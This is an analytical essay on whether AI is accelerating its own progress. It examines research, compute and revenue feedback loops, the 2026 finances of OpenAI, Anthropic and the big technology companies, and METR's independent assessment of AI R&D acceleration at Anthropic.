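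The figure of 6.5, the slope of Epoch's index against the logarithm of training compute, has the best data behind it. Using it here assumes that better methods and more compute affect capability equally. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on that assumption, because they found that the benefit of some methods depends on scale. The slope may also be too steep. GPT-4.5 gained about 11 points over GPT-4 from ten times the pre-training compute, while a slope of 6.5 would give 15. With the lower slope implied by that gain, the threshold rises to 21 per cent and the loop falls to about 0.43.

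Given these errors, the loop's value could be anywhere from under 0.3 to over one. The calculation is most useful for identifying what a laboratory would need to measure, above all how much more research it gets done when it adopts a slightly better model.

### When revenue also buys chips

The calculation so far holds chips and data constant. In a fuller version, Cunningham and colleagues let capability raise income, which pays for more of both. Progress then accelerates when three terms sum to more than one, even if each is below one. The terms represent the research loop, the loop through training compute and data, and the loop through chips that researchers use to run experiments and AI agents.

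If the research loop contributes 0.59, the others need to add only 0.41. If the money bought only training compute, a 10 per cent increase in that compute would have to produce models good enough to raise income by about 4 per cent. This assumes that chips and data eventually grow in step with income, which is reasonable for one company that can buy more without much affecting prices, but harder to defend for a whole industry competing for the same factories and power.

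*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the wider economy. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Together the research and economic loops produce a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, and Ord explains that such a date marks a point by which something left out of the model must take effect.

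Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* separately estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for software research alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These estimates assume that AI has already automated AI research, so they are weak evidence about what drove progress up to 2026. They do suggest that the slower physical loops could be the stronger ones.

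### Why an acceleration may not last

A loop that exceeds one today can fall below it later, because elasticities change as some parts of the work improve faster than others. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours, split evenly between two procedures, and AI can improve only the second. Making that procedure ten times as fast cuts the total to 55 hours, and making it infinitely fast would cut it only to 50. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second procedure makes the whole run 0.5 per cent more efficient, but after the tenfold gain it adds only 0.09 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the first procedure.

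Other gains have a natural limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In a test by METR, AI agents found cheap ways to speed up the training of a small language model, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human researchers could keep finding improvements.

Acceleration could also stay confined to certain skills. The research loop depends only on skills that improve training methods, such as writing fast code and running well-defined experiments, and a computer can easily check the results. A model could improve quickly at such work but slowly at judging a legal dispute. The research loop would then add little to the money loop, since most customers pay for the broader skills.

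Each cycle of a feedback loop also takes time. Ord illustrates this with an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster AI needs one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. This result requires the steps to shrink towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least, say, a month, only finitely many models can appear before any given date, so no singularity is possible however large each improvement is, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Economists' continuous equations don't capture this distinction because they assume that each gain can be reused immediately.

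### When AI does all the research

Tom Davidson made a more favourable case for software in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of a self-sustaining software acceleration at about 65 per cent and guessed that it would last until software was 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. His model left out limits on data and assumed that researchers could move at once to any tasks AI had not yet automated.

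Davidson and Daniel Eth developed the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a case in which AI systems can do every task in AI research and the number of chips stays constant. After comparing several fields, they estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which falls between estimates of eight months for training and under four months for the cost of running a model. They conclude that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which would make the return to research greater than one. Their estimate leaves out gains in capability that don't show up as efficiency, so the real return could be higher.

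Their conclusion is compatible with a present loop of 0.59. Under full automation, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency lets the same chips do 1 per cent more research work. The last two terms in the Cunningham condition then multiply to at least one instead of 0.59, so the outcome depends only on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that return at exactly 1, which is on the boundary. The two groups disagree less about the equations than about how much of the work AI must do before the equations apply.

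*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a reason to expect the loop to strengthen. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI contribution is comparable to the human one, its growth rate will mostly determine how fast total research effort grows. This assumes that AI can replace the human work that limits the pace of research.

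Tadepalli builds that condition into his model by requiring AI to do a growing share of research tasks and to do them with less and less compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips must be spread over more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed one. He estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

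Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Earlier central estimates of the return to software research run from 0.83, based on chess programs, to 1.89, based on language models. Evidence of this quality can't show whether the return is above or below one. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

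The standard equations also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion whether the count starts at a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because people or machines can usefully work on only so many parts of a project at once. It still predicts that full automation will produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

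### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

All these estimates of software returns largely leave open the objection that, if the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may have to wait to run experiments just as a thousand would.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how strongly companies shift between two inputs when their relative price changes. If *σ* is above one, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and a return to research greater than one is enough for acceleration. If *σ* is below one, a fixed amount of compute caps total research effort. Software progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

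They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, they substituted compute for labour, and the estimate of *σ* is 2.58.

But the models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, the relevant price is that of a whole experiment, and that price rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, their estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

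The data are not good enough to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

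Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. This holds if researchers can keep testing ideas at a fixed scale, but not if the tests have to grow with the frontier. Developers also use the improved algorithms in the next large model, so the number of frontier-sized experiments they can run stays the same. Careful design and reliable extrapolation from small models would help, and AI might become good at both. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small tests are less informative for the most valuable methods, since the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with compute. To the extent that new ideas behave like the transformer, the research loop can run no faster than developers can buy chips, so its speed depends on the money loop.

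## Whether capability pays for its own growth

If research can speed up only as fast as developers buy chips, it matters where the money for them comes from. Sales of a better model may bring in enough to pay for its successor, or the model may only help developers raise the money from investors.

### From Microsoft's first billion to ChatGPT

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which had announced GPT-2 five months earlier and had almost nothing to sell. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud, so some of the money would return to Microsoft.

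OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. Its staff expected modest interest, but more than a million people signed up within five days, and OpenAI often had to turn users away because its servers were full. Software developers could already pay to use closely related models, so the easy-to-use chat window probably explains the demand better than any jump in capability. The following January, Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, which newspapers, citing unnamed sources, put at $10 billion. The big technology companies then began racing to build data centres.

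### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI has not published full accounts. Most figures for it are run rates, which usually multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve.

| Date | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Press report; the finance chief gave "over $20 billion" |
| End of February 2026 | over $25 billion | Press report |
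| August 2026 | over $40 billion | Unnamed sources |
| End of September 2026 | close to $50 billion | Press report on documents for investors |

The finance chief's figures come from Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. The next two come from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*, and the August figure comes from Financial Express's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

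News reports first put OpenAI's revenue run rate at the end of September at about $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* relays a lower figure from the Financial Times, along with an unnamed person's explanation that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* instead says that investors added the 70 per cent growth OpenAI had reported to them to August's $40 billion, which gave $68 billion. Whichever explanation is right, a run rate from unnamed sources can be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

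The data on Anthropic are much better, because the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US market regulator on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. US rules require an auditor to examine the annual accounts in such a filing, but the 2026 quarterly figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*.

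| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2,980 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | −$8,060 million |
| January–March 2026 | $4,731 million | −$1,667 million |
| April–June 2026 | $11,555 million | +$974 million |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956 million | −$567 million |

Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47 per cent in the third. At the slower rate, revenue would still grow 4.6-fold in a year. The run rates Anthropic has announced closely match its accounts. Its May funding announcement, which the investor GIC (2026) also published, gave a run rate of more than $47 billion, and four times second-quarter revenue is $46 billion.

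### Who paid

In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and $12.65 billion on all its operations, according to a Reuters account of the prospectus in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In billions of dollars,

4.59 (revenue) − 7.33 (compute) − 5.32 (other costs) = −8.06.

Revenue covered 63 per cent of the compute bill and 36 per cent of all operating costs. Investors supplied the rest by buying shares and convertible notes, which are loans they can exchange for shares. Anthropic's reported net loss for the year was far larger than this shortfall, at $42 billion, mostly because those notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

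Anthropic's revenue rose quickly relative to its operating costs, and covered 96 per cent of them in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had therefore used a net $9.4 billion of outside money since its founding. Investors had paid for the early models, and the rest of their money was a reserve for chips the company had yet to receive.

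OpenAI depended on investors about as heavily in 2025. Leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so revenue covered 38 per cent of costs. Cunningham and colleagues state that outside investment pays for most of what laboratories spend. This was true of both companies in 2025, but by 2026 it was no longer true of Anthropic.

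In 2024, Anthropic's revenue was under $0.4 billion and OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion, far too little to have paid for that year's acceleration in AI progress. If money helped to cause the acceleration, most of it came from investors and from the older businesses of companies such as Microsoft and Google. Revenue from existing models became a large source of funding for new ones only after 2024.

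The earnings still depend on a steady supply of new models. Anthropic's direct cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 was $2.4 billion, only 15 per cent of revenue, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of compute. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions less than six months old, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so it would be harder for Anthropic than for most companies to cut research and rely on existing products for a while. If half the research budget counted as a cost of keeping current customers, the share of revenue left after serving them would fall from 85 per cent to about 56.

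This is strong evidence that capability brings in revenue, though perhaps only when a company is ahead of its rivals. Thezvi attributes the slower third quarter partly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers were mostly moving between suppliers, the industry as a whole had less new money for chips than we would infer from a single company's accounts.

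### The data-centre build-out

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. Their capital expenditure covers more than AI, but most of it now goes to chips and data centres.

| Period | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | about $250 billion | – |
| January–September 2025 | $257.4 billion | $401.7 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $496.7 billion | $498.0 billion |
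| 2026, full-year guidance | $720–740 billion | – |

The nine-month figures come from a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and the guidance comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The 2024 total is based on his calculation that spending in the third quarter of 2026, over $210 billion, was 84 per cent of it. Fitzgerald's nine-month total for 2026 is slightly higher, at over $515 billion, probably because he counts some leased equipment.

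The companies' spending nearly doubled in a year while the cash from their operations rose by 24 per cent, so their surplus shrank from $144 billion to about $1 billion. Their older businesses had been paying for the build-out, but by the autumn they could no longer do so alone. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

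They are raising money in the capital markets to cover the gap. With Oracle, the four companies sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, as LaC News24 reports in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet has also planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of its customer. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect bought a $10 billion stake for $4 billion. The sales may raise its share price and encourage other investors, even though no outside customer has yet paid for anything.

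Critics call such deals circular because the same money leaves a supplier as investment and comes back as revenue. The deals also concentrate risk, since if a customer failed, the supplier would lose both its investment and its orders. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, six companies that make chips or rent out computers (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

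Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes arrangements in which a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another of $63 billion. These deals add to Broadcom's exposure. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could have to repay lenders just as demand for its chips fell.

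Suppliers have good reason to make these deals with a customer that needs equipment years before it can earn anything from it, and judging by its accounts, Anthropic does not seem to depend on its suppliers' money to survive. It had spent little of its investors' money by June 2026, and its revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year was well above its $8.95 billion compute bill. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spent at least $100,000 a year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle 48 per cent of Anthropic's sales through their cloud marketplaces, but most of that money comes from other businesses.

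Anthropic's spending commitments are also too large to be explained entirely by circular investment, in which cloud providers fund their own customers. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. Even if Google invested the full amount and Anthropic spent all of it on Google's cloud, Anthropic would have to find nearly two thirds of the $121 billion elsewhere. The criticism that demand is circular fits OpenAI's 2025 accounts better. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, a major investor, and its revenue covered little more than a third of those costs.

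### Shortages of power and memory

More money speeds up AI progress only if it buys more computing. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, almost exactly as fast as its revenue. Two more years of growth at that rate would take OpenAI alone to about 19 gigawatts, roughly the output of 19 large nuclear reactors, but new power stations and transmission lines usually take much longer to build than a data centre.

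AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and new factories take years to build. When memory or power is short, buyers with more money bid up prices, but the total amount of computing may hardly change.

Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts the quarter's total compute bill at $9.9 billion, so short-term contracts made up about half. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third.

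Anthropic states in the filing that customers want more than its computers can supply. That would make the slower growth a supply problem, which more data centres could solve. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft similarly blamed its recent $5 billion cut in planned spending on late deliveries of capacity from other firms. But shortages can also encourage customers to order more than they will need, so current orders may overstate future demand.

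### Falling prices and the customers' profits

Competition passes much of the benefit of better models to customers. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. After such a cut, customers must run about 67 per cent more tasks for the developer's revenue to stay the same.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Part of that increase came from customers moving existing work to AI, which they can do only once for each kind of work. For that revenue to keep growing, they would have to find new uses for AI.

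Customers would need a reason to keep paying. In the summer of 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies for *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 per cent expected to raise it, although many expected to wait years for a payoff. This is good evidence of demand in the coming year but weaker evidence of demand after that, because customers who aren't yet making a profit from AI are spending in the expectation of one, much like the investors who paid for the early models.

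### The dispute over a bubble

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, usually because they expect to sell it for more. Business Today reports that the research firm New Constructs argued this was happening with Anthropic, calling its share sale the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and valuing the company at $150 billion. Anthropic then sold its shares at $83 each, which The Tech Portal equates to a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting all promised shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

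The case for a bubble also rests on the builders' finances. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash. PYMNTS reports that in the bank's November survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending. A loss of confidence could stop the build-out even if the revenue would have come eventually.

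Other analysts think the earnings can justify the price. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, and Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, which would value Anthropic at about $2.8 trillion. Thezvi quotes SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which called Anthropic's growth probably the most efficient scaling of a business in the history of capitalism. The best evidence for this view is how quickly revenue approached costs, rising from 36 per cent of costs in 2025 to 96 per cent half a year later.

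Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic can easily pay for the compute it has ordered if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but may struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar warning early in 2026, saying that a company goes bankrupt if it buys compute for tenfold annual growth and gets only fivefold.

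Third-quarter growth was already below that, at an annual rate of 4.6-fold. But Anthropic could meet its signed contracts with much slower growth. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, $69.8 billion of the company's $895.4 billion in commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year therefore average about $116 billion a year through 2030. If compute continued to take 58 per cent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. It could reach that from its present $68 billion in two years by growing 1.7-fold a year.

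The evidence for real demand is therefore stronger than the evidence that this demand can support current share prices. Anthropic could meet its commitments and still disappoint investors who paid for faster growth. Even in a bubble, the money loop could still have sped up AI, because chips bought on mistaken expectations train models just as well. But a bubble would mean that the loop had depended on borrowed money and would slow when the lending stopped.

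### Figures to watch until late 2028

Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter, so several of the disputed points should become measurable.

| Measure | Latest figure | If demand lasts | If this is a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $68 billion | about $200 billion by late 2028 | stalls below about $116 billion |
| Its revenue per dollar of compute | $1.71 | stays above about $1.50 | falls below $1.50 as new capacity arrives |
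| Four technology companies' surplus after capital expenditure | $1 billion in nine months | recovers while spending stays high | recovers only because they cut spending |
| Large US companies planning to cut AI budgets | none of 180 | few, with more reporting profits from AI | many, after disappointing returns |

The $1.50 threshold follows from Anthropic's third-quarter accounts. Costs other than compute and the donation charge came to a third of revenue, so the company makes an operating loss if compute costs more than two thirds of revenue.

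A company may cut data-centre spending because it lacks customers or because it cannot get power and memory. The price of renting chips would help to distinguish the two. If rents stay high after a cut, computing is still scarce and limited supply is slowing the loop. If rents fall while data centres stand partly idle, the builders have overestimated demand. OpenAI's listing, which its executives now expect in early 2027, would add a second set of audited accounts and show whether Anthropic's recovery from heavy losses was typical of the industry.

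## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The 0.59 estimate of the research loop's strength depended heavily on Anthropic engineers' own guesses about how much more they achieve with Claude. METR tested the loop more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined Anthropic's internal records to see whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, why.

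### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

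Anthropic shared much more than AI companies usually publish. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data, which includes training compute in each area of work, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive.

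METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and compared the index's growth before and after October 2025. The records included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders who follow only released models would therefore have missed the latest part of the trend.

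| What METR or Anthropic estimated | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

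On the main estimate, Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project agreed with that judgement, but the METR team as a whole did not fully agree.

### What a doubled pace requires

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more compute, but the growth rate did not rise enough to explain the change. All the extra progress would therefore have to come from methods and data, which must have started improving at much more than twice their earlier rate.

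With the round figures used earlier, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, fivefold from compute and threefold from efficiency. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the index's pace would require effective compute to grow 15², or 225-fold, a year. Compute would still supply a factor of five, so methods and data would have to supply the remaining factor of 45.

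| Pace compared with before | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in efficiency needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.3 times | 34-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 1.4 times | 44-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 2 times | 225-fold | 45-fold |
| 3 times | 3,375-fold | 675-fold |

These figures are illustrative because Anthropic has not published its own growth rates. But even the highest published estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, is far below 45-fold. If the calculation starts from tenfold growth instead, a doubled pace would require 500-fold growth.

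METR thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, according to its summary, which uncutnews.ch reproduces in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, such an acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. Based on the internal evidence, most of the team nevertheless came to believe that the acceleration had happened.

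Three explanations could reconcile the figures. Anthropic may have found improvements in method much larger than any outsiders have measured. The true acceleration may be nearer 1.3, which would require an efficiency gain within the published range. Or Anthropic may have bought and generated training problems that closely resemble benchmark tasks, which can raise scores without making training more efficient in general. METR saw internal estimates of algorithmic progress that bear directly on this question, but Anthropic redacted them.

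Even a 45-fold annual gain in efficiency would not prove that the loop had crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Going from a threefold to a 45-fold annual gain means that efficiency grows about 3.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A loop with a constant strength of 0.71, which is below the threshold, would eventually produce the same speedup if staff and chips grew steadily.

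### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, meaning the progress beyond what the earlier pace would have produced. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, AI contributed 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. If the pace is only 1.3 times the earlier one, AI contributed 0.24 of the added 0.3.

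METR reached this guess partly by ruling out other causes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. This argument is weaker if the list leaves out a plausible cause, such as several breakthroughs in a row. Most of METR's reasons for dismissing the other explanations are in the redacted evidence.

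The start of the acceleration is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The timing seems to fit, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code unaided for hours. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration's continuation through 2026, as AI took on more of the work, is better evidence.

Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's own published index, Claude's share of the company's AI research rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, with people still supervising. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey from a year earlier, in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully hand over at most 20 per cent of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. The two figures measure different things, since a task that an engineer would happily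 hand over may matter little to the research.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly all of that research will be automated by the end of the year. The projection covers a longer period than the data it is based on. It also relies on each further 10 per cent of the work being equally easy to automate, although people would normally automate the easiest parts first.

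Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. One described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions in several areas. If AI mainly lets people try more ideas, its value depends on how many chips they have for testing those ideas and how well they choose among the results.

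OpenAI has released no comparable outside assessment in this period. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028, but that is a target. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models has reportedly grown 100-fold, which shows heavy use of AI but doesn't show that discoveries are coming faster.

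### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Merged code has passed any checks the company requires and become part of its software. It is easy to count, but it doesn't measure the other parts of research, such as choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. AI makes the coding eight times as fast, and the researcher keeps the same timetable. Each week now produces eight times as much code but no more thought about what to test. How much more research this produces depends on how far extra code can make up for the other work:

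- If the other work strictly limits the results, research output does not rise at all.
- If the two partly replace each other and count equally, a standard economic formula gives √(8 × 1), or about 2.8 times as much research.
- If only the amount of code had been holding the researcher back, output rises eightfold.

The researcher could also spend less time coding and more on other work. If extra code can't replace that other work, the best plan is to write only as much code as each project needs. A project that took 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work would then take 2.5 and 20, so the researcher would finish projects about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would finish them only twice as fast.

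Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies this reasoning in reverse. If other work were a strict limit and took half of a researcher's time, useful code could not have more than doubled, yet Anthropic reports an eightfold rise. Under every model he tried, he infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

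His conclusion holds only if a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line from before 2025. AI systems may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may run many small tests they wouldn't have bothered with before. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing product ideas faster and more cheaply while finding good ones about as often as before. If that is common at Anthropic, much of the eightfold increase is code with little research value. Counting successful experiments, or improvements that reached a finished model, would be more informative than counting lines.

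### Why METR gives little weight to staff estimates

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

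METR had already criticized this kind of evidence in the spring. Anthropic had used a staff survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

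In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on some tasks but not on others. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to present productivity. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

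People may also work much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found a median reported gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks has probably added some that were not worth doing before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR had reasons to doubt these numbers too, but their slow rise fits a twofold change in Anthropic's progress better than a twelvefold gain in productivity does.

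A laboratory could have very productive staff but only modestly faster progress if their extra experiments have to wait for chips. Staff may therefore answer polls honestly about how their work feels, and their answers may still be a poor guide to how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions, which depended on redacted material, and could disclose that they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

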